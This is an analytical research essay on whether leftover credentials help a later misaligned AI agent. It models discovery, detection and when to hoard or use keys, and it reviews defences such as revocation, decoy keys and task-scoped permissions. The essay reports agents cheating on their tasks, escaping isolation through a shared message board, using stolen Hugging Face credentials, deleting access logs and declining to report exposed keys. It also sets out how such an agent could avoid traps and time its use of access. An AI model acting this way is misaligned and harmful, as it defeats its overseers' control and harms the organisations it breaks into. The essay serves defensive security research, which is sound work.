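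The formula treats exposed credentials and break-ins as alternatives, but the agents at OpenAI combined them. The 14 Hugging Face credentials gave access only to users' accounts, and the agents still needed flaws in the company's systems to get further. Removing the exposed credentials might have stopped the attack, or it might only have delayed it, because the agents could perhaps have opened their own accounts.

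Credentials found in public are also a better substitute for leftover access in some systems than in others. They are whatever people happened to publish, so they are most useful to an agent that can work with almost any account. The access that agents leave behind is concentrated in the systems where agents work, including the private networks of the companies that build them. In July, agents used credentials they found in public to get into accounts at Hugging Face and other outside services, but the key that gave a later model control of OpenAI's own package server came from earlier agents.

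## Whether a later agent could find old access and use it unnoticed

To benefit from a working key, a later agent has to learn that the key exists and where it is, judge that it is safe to try, and get what it needs before anyone cancels the key.

These steps multiply. Let v be the chance that a leftover still works, k the chance that the agent locates it, j the chance that the agent decides to use it, and u the chance that it finishes before losing access. If each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold, then

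L = v × k × j × u.

If v is 0.64, GitGuardian's survival rate for the oldest leaked keys it retested, and we assume that k is 0.3, j is 0.5 and u is 0.7, then L is about 0.07. Raising v to 1, so that keys never expired, would increase L to about 0.11, while raising k to 0.9 instead, so that the agent found 90% of them, would increase it to about 0.20. How well agents find leftover access can therefore matter more than how long it lasts.

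### How agents told one another about access

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left a detailed record of how they learned about access. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

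The board was on the package server, which the agents already used to get software. One agent with a task it couldn't solve noticed traces of other agents there and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, it posted them immediately, so every other agent on the board could get them by reading the post. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

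Most agents never used the board, though. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 1,200 that did were probably well under a tenth of the total. Those that found the board usually had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat. An agent making progress on its task has little reason to explore, but a misaligned agent might explore regardless of its task.

The board also became harder to search as it grew. By the evening of July 9, just listing its top level produced 14 megabytes of text. One agent created a personal mailbox to cope with this, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same idea independently. Files were also hard to recover, because agents had to split them into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them, or 77%. A later agent might recover more, but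 it would have to know which files were worth the effort.

### Handover or cooperation

Much of the apparent handover in July was cooperation between agents running at the same time. About ten hours after the main board appeared, its founder sent a file of findings to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer read the file and skipped an inspection the founder had already finished. Later that day, the founder tested a technique from the newcomer's project. The founder was still running and could answer questions, whereas an agent that finds a forgotten settings file has nobody to ask.

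Agents that arrived later are better evidence. OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, and many found the board and joined its projects. Most of the agents on the board stopped running early on July 12. After July 13, another group rediscovered the board and adopted a way of signing messages that the earlier agents had developed. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this later group, which fell outside the dates OpenAI had set, so their findings don't establish whether it also picked up working credentials from the board. The key material that agents used on July 19 to regain control of the package server shows that access did pass between agents by at least one route.

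OpenAI had also erased an earlier board on July 6, when it replaced the package server. Agents began new runs on the evening of July 7 and were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours. The founder of the main board didn't know that any other board had existed. Greenblatt (2026) notes in his summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had used such boards in training since May. They may have learned the habit there. If so, erasing the notes removed the access recorded in them but not the agents' tendency to build a new record.

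All of this happened over days or weeks, on one company's systems, between closely related agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the unreleased research model. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale. The agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because the writer and reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A different model reading the same notes a year later might not understand them. The July evidence therefore supports a high k between near-copies within days, but provides almost no evidence about k for a successor that arrives months later.

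### What the agents left in public

The agents stored tools and stolen data in public repositories on Hugging Face. Security researchers writing for SC Media found two of these repositories and catalogued 544 objects. They retrieved 510, including source code for tools, command output and files copied from Hugging Face. The uploads covered 8 hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, so the collection is a small sample.

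The stored material included credentials with very different lifetimes. A cloud credential lasted about six hours, and an agent stored it two or three hours into that period, so a successor would have had three or four hours to find and use it. A database credential had no expiry date and would work until someone changed it. An agent that arrived a week later could have used only the database credential, if nobody had changed it.

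The researchers also found five files from an earlier security evaluation by an AI agent, including its private strategy notes, session transcript and error log. The July agents had copied these from Hugging Face's systems to get hints for passing their own test, not to find old access. But an agent that seeks out its predecessors' notes would also find any keys written in them. Another file contained 55 of Hugging Face's internal configuration records. Such records can help an intruder understand a network even after every stolen key has expired.

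A later agent can easily find a public store, but so can everyone else. Anyone watching the repositories could have collected the credentials as they arrived. Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service whose subscribers can still download them. The researchers reported the credentials to the affected party, which could then cancel them. A record that raises k for a later agent may therefore lower v, because defenders and criminals can read it too.

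### What an agent remembers

According to Ding and colleagues, an agent can keep permissions, credentials, lists of unfinished tasks and records of past actions from one session to the next. A later agent could use these to find out where a key is, what it opens and when it last worked.

The July message board helped pass information to later agents. When the system reset an agent's machine, the agent lost its recent memory but its messages on the board survived, and some agents apparently saved notes there for that reason. Agents also posted updates. After Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, one agent told the others that a credential was no longer valid. That would keep a later agent from trying it and perhaps setting off an alarm.

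An agent's memory can also lose the details it would need to use old access. Many memory systems condense old records, and Ding and colleagues warn that this can delete a precise identifier or date while leaving a summary that still scores well on tests of recall. An agent might remember that it once had access to the billing database but not which key it used. An old note can also override newer evidence because nothing marks the note as out of date, so an agent might keep trying a key that the company cancelled months ago.

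A company that replaces its agent with another firm's product may not transfer the old agent's memory. Memory is most useful for finding old access when the same agent stays in service or when several agents share a workspace. It therefore matters most for an agent whose goals change during deployment.

### What defenders know

A leftover is most useful to a later agent when the agent has a record of it and the defenders don't.

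| | Defenders have a record | Defenders have no record |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent has a record** | The agent has to use it before cleanup removes it | It can last for years, and the agent knows where it is |
| **The agent has no record** | Cleanup can remove it before anyone finds it | It stays unused until someone finds it by chance |

Defenders' records have large gaps. Help Net Security reports that some agents in Arrakis Security's study of idle agents had connections to services outside their listed integrations. A company that relied on the list would miss those connections.

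Accounts on outside services are even harder to track. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents collected data from 55 government and institutional websites. The agents set up temporary email inboxes and private accounts on a scanning service, then deleted access logs or left them inaccessible. The firm couldn't tell whether the agents meant to hide their activity or were working around the limits of a test. The organisations whose data they collected would have had no reason to list those accounts. But deleting the records makes the accounts harder for a later agent to find, unless an earlier agent kept a note somewhere else.

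Even with full cooperation from the developer, reconstructing what agents did is slow and expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis to study roughly 1,300 transcripts and the contents of one message board. They estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board during the week. Some communication took place elsewhere, and the researchers took some time to catch errors made by their AI assistants. An investigation can find most of the activity and still miss some of the credentials in it.

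A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the misconduct, but none did. One agent noticed exposed credentials, wondered whether to report them, and decided that wasn't its task. These agents were already trying to cheat, so agents doing honest work might report more. Still, a company shouldn't assume that an agent that finds an old key will report it.

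Defenders can remove access without finding it, which is a large advantage. OpenAI erased the first message board by replacing the server, without needing to read the messages. Mass revocation likewise removes access that defenders haven't found.

### Judging whether an old key is safe

Defenders may plant keys as traps, so an agent that finds a key has to judge whether anyone is monitoring its use. A record of where the key came from helps. Suppose an agent finds 50 keys, five of them planted. If it picks one at random, it has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm. But if its notes show that the company issued 40 of the keys for real jobs, it can use only those 40 and avoid all five traps.

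Defenders can respond by turning real keys into traps. If they cancel 20 of the 40 and watch for anyone who tries them, half of the keys the agent considers safe will expose it when used. The agent can tell from the notes that a key was once genuine, but not what the company has done with it since.

Notes may also be false. On July 13, an agent on the message board accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action it hadn't intended. One agent pointed out in its reasoning that anybody could post under any name. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys for signing their messages and had sent 429 signed messages. Matching signatures show that two messages came from the same writer, but not that the writer was honest or that an old password still works. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Defenders who found such a board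 could probably add a note directing later agents to a planted access key.

The July agents showed only limited caution. One had several stolen Hugging Face tokens and picked one from an account that looked established, because the owner of a private dataset would be more likely to approve its request. Another considered keeping a method off the board, since a rush of agents might prompt the service to close the gap. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but that their reasoning about avoiding detection by people was rare and weak. These agents were trying to pass a test within days. A misaligned agent with a longer plan would have more reason to worry about people noticing, so its j could be lower than theirs.

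### Whether a valid login looks normal

Intruders like valid credentials because systems accept them and the login can look like ordinary work. Such logins blend in best on accounts that people or programs use every day. Access that is truly left over is no longer used for anything, so any use of it is a change from the account's recent activity.

Suppose a company has 1,000 idle accounts, and each month 1% of them come back into use for legitimate reasons, such as a quarterly report. An alarm that goes off whenever an idle account becomes active would go off about ten times a month. A misaligned agent using one of these accounts would add an eleventh alarm, and a security team can investigate all eleven. It couldn't investigate every login on active accounts, which might number a million a month. A decoy key planted by the security team would give an even clearer signal, because nobody has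 a legitimate reason to use it.

However, using old access sets off an alarm only if the company has set one up. Cloudflare took nine days to detect the intruder who tried its four overlooked credentials. Companies that have made no one responsible for an idle agent are unlikely to notice if it starts acting again.

A request can also attract notice because of where it comes from. In July, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. Requests from an agent working inside the company that issued the key might not stand out this way.

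Some leftover access can be used with little sign of misuse. According to Help Net Security, outsiders could still start about a quarter of the idle agents in the Arrakis study, because those agents accepted requests without checking who had sent them. An agent started this way uses its own credentials from its usual location, so a defender who looked only at the login would see nothing unusual. The table compares several kinds of access, and its entries are judgements.

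| What the later agent uses | How it looks to defenders | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A key to an account that nobody uses | A login after a long silence | An alarm on idle accounts |
| A spare copy of a key that a working program still uses | One more login among many | An odd location, time or amount of activity |
| An idle agent that outsiders can start | A familiar agent doing a job | A run that nobody scheduled |
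| A standing approval | A routine action with no new request | A check of the action itself |
| A planted key | A login that nobody should be making | Any use at all |

### How quickly defenders notice

The 2026 incidents give a few data points on detection, but not a reliable average. Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after they ran their first command on its systems, while OpenAI took 12 days to discover what its own agents had done. An outside firm later traced the activity involving the 55 websites. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI says it notifies organisations when it identifies a potential impact on their systems, so some owners may learn about such activity only when OpenAI tells them.

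Whether two days is fast enough depends on what the agent wants. If the risk of discovery is constant and D is the median time to detection, the chance of staying undetected for a time t is

u = (1/2)^(t/D).

If the median time to detection is two days, an agent that needs 12 hours has an 84% chance of finishing undetected, while one that needs ten days has a 3% chance. The July agents did their work in under nine hours. Researchers writing for SC Media think a human team would have spread it over weeks or months. Faster agents therefore raise u even if defenders get no worse at detection.

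Two days is probably too short an estimate of the median time to detect quiet use of a single old key, since the July attack involved hundreds of agents and thousands of failed attempts, which made it easier to notice. It may be too long for an account with a good alarm. The known cases also make detection look more reliable than it is, because they leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered.

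### When to use hidden access

An agent with leftover access that still works may do better to wait before using it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyses this choice for states that hold secret ways into an opponent's computers, which it calls resources. A resource's persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its holder doesn't use it now, and its stealth, S, is the same chance if its holder does use it now. S is normally lower than P because using a resource may reveal it.

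The holder knows how much is at stake today but not how much will be at stake later, only how likely each level is. It therefore picks a threshold T and uses the resource whenever the stakes, s, are at least that high. Let G(T) be the average gain on those occasions. Let w be the discount factor, so that w = 0.9 means that a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today. The value of holding the resource is then

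V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

The first part covers a year in which the holder uses the resource and the second a year in which it waits. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

In the paper's example, a roll of a die sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. Let P be 0.8, S be 0.4 and w be 0.9, and try a threshold of 3. Four of the six faces are high enough, so Pr(s ≥ T) is 2/3, and the average gain on those faces is (3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/4 = 4.5. The value is

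V = (2/3 × 4.5) / [(1 − 0.72) + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.4] = 3 / 0.52 ≈ 5.77.

This is the holder's best strategy. Using the resource every year is worth 5.47, and waiting for a six is worth only 2.94.

Using the resource today lowers its chance of surviving by P − S, so the holder gives up w(P − S)V in expected future value. Here that is 0.36 × 5.77, or about 2.1. This explains the threshold, since a gain of 2 is slightly less than the holder gives up and a gain of 3 is more.

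The threshold rises with persistence, because the resource is more likely to survive a wait, and falls with stealth, because the resource is more likely to survive being used. If P and S are both 0.8, the resource is worth using every year. The threshold also rises when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy in the same example is to wait for at least 8, so the holder acts on three faces instead of four.

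Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four past cases, and in three of them they judge that the timing fits the model. One is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It avoided detection for 17 months but depended on four undisclosed flaws, any of which someone might have found and repaired, so under the model it was best used early. This is a weak test, because they estimated the stakes, persistence and stealth after they knew what had happened. Their benchmark for stealth is also from a 2012 study, well before attackers or defenders used AI agents. In that study, attacks using undisclosed flaws lasted 312 days on average.

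### What the model implies for a stock of access

The model suggests which leftover credentials would be worth keeping, though it was not written about AI agents. P is about 0.87 for a key from a group with a five-year half-life, and about 0.19 with the five-month half-life estimated for idle agents' access. If use halves the chance of survival, as in the paper's main example, the agent should use the short-lived key at the first opportunity, however small the gain, and keep the long-lived one for a roll of 3 or more. A stock worth holding would therefore consist mostly of credentials that never expire.

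An agent that cares only about its current task places no value on gains after that task, so its w is zero and it should use any access it finds rather than save it for later. The July agents mostly behaved this way, and began exploiting the Hugging Face credentials on the day they found them. A coherent agent with a distant goal would have a higher w, and if the occasions that mattered to it were very rare, it could leave good access unused for years. Axelrod and Iliev likewise warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low.

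The number of keys an agent holds matters when discovery of one could lead the company to cancel the rest. Suppose an agent has ten keys like the one in the example, each worth 5.77 to it. If using one puts only that key at risk, the expected loss is still 0.36 × 5.77, or about 2.1. If discovery would lead the company to cancel all ten, the expected loss is 0.36 × 57.7, or about 21, which is more than the agent could gain from using any single key. The agent would do better to leave all ten alone until the stakes were high enough and then use them together. Defenders would see no activity for a long time and then a lot at once.

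An agent that keeps a stock of keys also needs to know which ones still work, and it has to use a key to test it. If each check carries a 2% risk of discovery, an agent that checks a key every month for two years has a 38% chance of being discovered. Volt Typhoon accepted this risk when it returned to its targets to test its access. An agent that doesn't check has to plan without knowing whether its keys still work. It could reduce the risk by reading expiry dates or watching for notices of revocation, but many old keys have no expiry date and are revoked without notice.

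Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for undisclosed flaws, each flaw becomes less likely to stay secret, so its holder should use it sooner. The same should hold for leftover keys as more AI systems scan for them. An agent that used a key sooner would gain less from waiting, and defenders would have more chances to notice it.

The model also assumes that a lost resource can't be replaced. If the agent could replace an exposed key at a loss of 1, exposure would set it back by about 1 rather than 5.77. The expected loss from using the key would fall from 2.1 to about 0.36, and even the smallest gain would justify using it. A highly capable agent therefore has little reason to hoard ordinary credentials, though it might still protect a trusted role that took years to build. Hoarding makes most sense for an agent that couldn't easily regain access, but that agent would also be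 harmed most by any alarms it might set off when checking that its saved credentials still work.

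## When leftovers would change the outcome

The formula U = L(1 − F) covers an agent that needs to enter one system once, but most large aims require more than one entry. An agent that wanted to disrupt a power company might have to get into an employee's account, then the office network, then the equipment controls, and failing at any step would end the plan.

### A plan with several steps

Let k now stand for the number of necessary steps, and let F and L apply to each step separately. With leftovers, the agent gets through one step with probability F + L(1 − F). If the steps are independent, the uplift for the whole plan is

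U = (F + L(1 − F))ᵏ − Fᵏ.

Nobody has measured F, L or k for a misaligned agent, so all their values from here on are illustrative assumptions. The table uses an L of 0.3 and compares a one-step plan with a five-step plan.

| Assumed F | Uplift, one step | Five steps without leftovers | Five steps with leftovers | Uplift, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.00001 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
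| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.085 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.143 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.014 |

In a one-step task, the weakest agent gains most because it fails most often and needs only one working leftover. In the five-step plan, an agent with an F of 0.1 would fail 4.5 steps on average and would need leftovers to make up for all of those failures. An agent with an F of 0.8 fails one step on average, so a single leftover in the right place can be enough for its plan to succeed. An agent with an F of 0.99 usually completes the plan without leftovers.

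The uplift peaks at about 0.145 when F is 0.76. An agent with that F completes the plan 26% of the time without leftovers and 40% of the time with them. The uplift stays above 0.1 for any F between about 0.55 and 0.91. Agents in that range are capable but not certain to succeed, and would complete the plan between 5% and about 60% of the time without leftovers.

As plans get longer, the peak moves towards more reliable agents, from an F of 0.41 for two steps to 0.88 for ten. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, which has less than an even chance of getting 69 steps right in a row. With L at 0.3, leftovers would add about 0.12 to that agent's chance of completing all 69 steps, compared with 0.014 for five steps. An agent that can enter almost any single system might still benefit from leftovers in a very long plan,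 though few plans would need fresh access 69 times.

### The two replies assume different worlds

The substitution reply works only if entry is easy (F close to one), and the decay reply works only if the organisation cleans up its old keys thoroughly (L close to zero). But an organisation that cleans up thoroughly probably makes entry hard too, so evidence for one reply in a particular organisation will often count against the other.

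Either reply can still be right despite this conflict, because one is enough to make leftovers unimportant in a given organisation. But neither covers an organisation where entry is hard and cleanup is poor. The next table shows all four combinations of entry and cleanup for a five-step plan.

| Entry and cleanup | Assumed F | Assumed L | Success without leftovers | Success with leftovers | Uplift | Reply that applies |
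|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy entry, poor cleanup | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.951 | 0.975 | 0.024 | Substitution |
| Easy entry, good cleanup | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.002 | Both |
| Hard entry, good cleanup | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.014 | Decay |
| Hard entry, poor cleanup | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.328 | 0.25 | Neither |

With hard entry and poor cleanup, the uplift is about ten times as large as in any other case. An organisation in that position is still much safer than one with easy entry, where the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time. A high uplift means that cleanup would help a lot, but an organisation with a low uplift may be in far more danger.

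The value of cleanup also depends on how hard entry already is. If an organisation starts with easy entry and poor cleanup, improving cleanup lowers the agent's chance by about 2 percentage points, from 97.5% to 95.3%. If it makes entry hard first, the chance falls to 32.8%, and the same cleanup then lowers it by about 24 points, to 9.2%. A company that started with cleanup could easily conclude that it was a waste of money.

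Much of the dispute is therefore about how common hard entry with poor cleanup is. The combination would be rare if organisations that made entry hard were also careful about cleanup, but Cloudflare came close to it in 2023, when its controls kept an intruder out of most of its systems and four overlooked credentials gave access to the rest. AI could make the combination more common, because software that finds and repairs flaws would lower F without removing agents' old permissions.

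Suppose a plan also has to pass through five organisations, one for each step. All five clean up poorly, but three are easy to enter and two are hard. The agent succeeds 35% of the time without leftovers and 63% with them, an uplift of 28 percentage points. If the two hard-to-enter organisations clean up, the uplift falls to 3 points. If the other three clean up instead, it falls only to 27. Cleanup therefore reduces the uplift most in well-defended organisations, even though careless ones probably have more old keys to remove.

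### How far to trust the formula

The tables hold L constant as F rises, but a more capable agent is probably better at finding and using old access too. In the earlier example, F and L depend on the same skill, c, and three leftovers in ten still work, so F is c and L is 0.3c. The uplift is then at most 0.075 in a one-step task, but it reaches about 0.11 in a five-step plan, when c is about 0.82. Very weak agents now gain almost nothing. So even if the substitution reply is right about skill, leftovers can still help a capable agent with a long plan.

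The closest research on who gains most from extra help studies people using AI, not AI agents using leftover access. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, each as a series of steps that all have to succeed. They found that AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Their estimates came from a small group of experts and from language models imitating experts, and they advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that the benefit of leftover access in real attacks would peak neatly at one level of capability.

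The formula treats the steps as independent, but real steps rarely are. Murray and colleagues note that once an intruder has found a way to move between machines, later moves may be easier because the same method can work again. They therefore estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous step succeeded.

Tests of AI agents on ordinary tasks suggest that dependence between the parts of a task can raise or lower success. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four independent short ones, it would have completed 33.0% of long tasks, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that a model that makes a mistake tends to persist in it. However, the average for all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, and the same calculation gives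 only about 34%. Some of the other models probably did better than they would have if the parts were independent.

It is hard to tell whether one failure causes the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the agent, or the task may just have been hard.

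The same problem affects research on task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's risk of failure might stay roughly constant throughout a task, as it would if the steps were independent and equally difficult. Later analyses concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the risk never changed within a task. Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations, but Zhao's results still depend on assumptions the data can't verify.

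Dependence between steps can greatly change the uplift. With hard entry and poor cleanup, the uplift was 0.25 when the steps were independent. If half of all networks instead let the agent through every step, and F is only 0.2 in the other half, F still averages 0.6 but the uplift falls to 0.04. Leftovers add nothing in the easy half, and in the hard half they would have to make up for about four failures out of five.

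Dependence between leftovers has the opposite effect. If F is 0.6 at each step independently, but the five leftovers are equally likely to all work or all fail, the uplift rises to 0.46, because half the time the agent wouldn't need any fresh access.

Giving every step the same F also ignores the possibility that one step is much harder than the rest, in which case one leftover at that step can add more than several elsewhere. Suppose F is 0.95 at four steps and 0.05 at the fifth, so the agent completes the plan about 4% of the time. A leftover with an L of 0.5 at the hard step would add 39 percentage points, while leftovers with the same L at all four easy steps would together add less than half a point.

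A leftover position with authority over others could make the hard step possible. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* measures an agent's reach by combining its own permissions with those of every agent it can influence, directly or through intermediaries. In one of its invented examples, an agent writes to a queue of signing authorisations, and a second agent reads the queue and has access to software release records. Those records wouldn't appear in a list of the first agent's permissions. The paper reports no experiments and deliberately counts paths of influence that might never work in practice, so it is more useful for identifying which positions to examine closely than for estimating L for any of them.

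**More than one attempt.** A tiny uplift can matter if there are enough attempts. With an F of 0.1 and an L of 0.3, leftovers raise the chance of completing the five-step plan from 0.00001 to 0.007. Over a thousand independent attempts, they raise the chance of at least one success from 1% to more than 99%. This is an extreme case, because each attempt needs its own supply of leftovers and defenders must learn nothing from the failures. The calculation best fits many copies of a weak agent, each working in a different organisation. The formula also assumes that an agent makes the attempt with or without leftovers, although in Carlsmith's framework an agent can decide to try because its odds have improved.

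### Which measures change which quantity

Security measures can act on F, L or k. The table gives the main effect of each, and its entries are judgements.

| Measure | Main effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing flaws and isolating systems | Lowers F | Leaves old access in place |
| Setting expiry dates | Lowers L | Misses credentials that have no date or that a program can renew |
| Closing permissions when the work ends | Lowers L | Needs a reliable sign that the work has ended |
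| Granting only what the task needs | Lowers L, because there is less to leave behind | Blocks some legitimate work |
| Setting alarms on decoys and idle accounts | Lowers L, by deterring or interrupting the agent | Works only if someone responds |
| Checking permission again at each sensitive action | Lowers both L and F | Causes delays, and people may approve without much thought |
| Requiring a second approval | Raises k | Fails if the same agent can influence both approvers |

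Raising k, the number of steps, lowers the agent's chance of success even if nobody removes the leftover access. When entry is hard and cleanup is poor, adding a sixth step of the same difficulty lowers that chance from 33% to 26%.

Measures that lower F have gaps. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, lists several. People who review an agent's requests get tired of approving them, the software that isolates the agent can itself have flaws, and the rules in different tools may become inconsistent. An approval system also can't determine whether an action that the rules permit is wise.

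Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when earlier approvals persisted. This is a reason to work on L as well, though they didn't study misaligned agents.

Closing permissions at the right moment is hard. Santos-Grueiro's monitor ends a permission when trusted evidence shows that the work is over, such as a passed test that the monitor itself started. It ignores an agent's statement that the work is complete. A misaligned agent might still keep a permission open by never finishing the work, so adding a time limit would be sensible.

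Work already under way is a further problem, because an action approved before its permission is cancelled can still go ahead unless something checks the permission again just before the action takes effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes freezing all the authority that came from one original grant and accounting for the work the system has already let through. This matters most when agents delegate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that starts several helpers and is then shut down, while the helpers keep running unnoticed. It recommends passing the shutdown signal to every helper, giving each helper narrower permissions than its supervisor has, and checking those permissions again at every sensitive action.

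Another approach gives agents a reason to hand permissions back. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that an agent should count unused authority as a continuing penalty when it plans, and should have an explicit way to release it. If earlier agents are well behaved, this could reduce the access they leave for a later misaligned agent. A misaligned agent could ignore the penalty in its own planning, so the paper calls for a separate system to enforce each release.

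### Permissions that fit the task

Granting an agent only the access each task needs is the measure with the most detailed recent evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to an agent's lasting identity. Companies more often give an agent all the access its role might ever require. A finance agent then has access to the accounts even while formatting a report, and any of that access could remain after it is no longer needed.

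Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if three checks agree:

- A fixed ceiling sets out what the agent's department may use.
- A classifier, here a small language model trained for this one job, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- A set of rules blocks risky combinations, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites, except in departments whose work requires them.

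The design and the test data came from Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). The data consist of 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The main measure was the share of authority that the system removed, compared with granting all 15 permissions every time. The riskiest permissions counted three times as much as the safest.

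The department ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the authority and left an agent with about 11 permissions on average. The ceiling and classifier together removed 84.4% and left an average of between two and three. The rules against risky combinations added nothing, because the classifier never granted a combination that they would have blocked. When Noyan removed the classifier to see what would happen if an attacker got past it, the rules cut the authority of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

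*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such systems by how often they wrongly refuse permission as well as by how many attacks they prevent. The results were weaker by that standard, since 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed when the ceiling and classifier were used together. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should keep this below 10% while also granting few unnecessary permissions, and no version achieved both. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. If employees responded to refusals by manually granting broad permissions, they could create new leftovers.

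The classifier has the advantage of judging only the task description, not the agent's behaviour. It was nearly as accurate overall as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, and Noyan argues that the classifier wouldn't need to improve as agents become more capable. Most other forms of oversight get harder as the capability gap between the agent and its supervisor grows. But a misleading task description could lead the classifier to grant too much access, and Noyan tested only legitimate tasks.

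The effect on L is uncertain. The classifier removed 78% of the authority that remained under the department ceiling. If L fell by the same share, from 0.5 to about 0.11, the uplift with hard entry and poor cleanup would fall from 0.25 to about 0.03. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the remaining permissions are mostly ones that tasks need, and these can still be left in place after a task ends. The classifier's mistakes could also matter out of proportion to their number, because permission to read databases, one of the riskiest on the list, made up a quarter of the unnecessary grants in the version that Noyan recommends.

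Noyan suggests handling leftover access by creating an agent for a single task and deleting it, along with its credentials, when the task ends. That would suit short jobs better than work that continues for weeks. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* also leaves out fully autonomous agents, because there is no employee whose role could set a limit on their access. Those agents may be the most likely to build up old access unnoticed.
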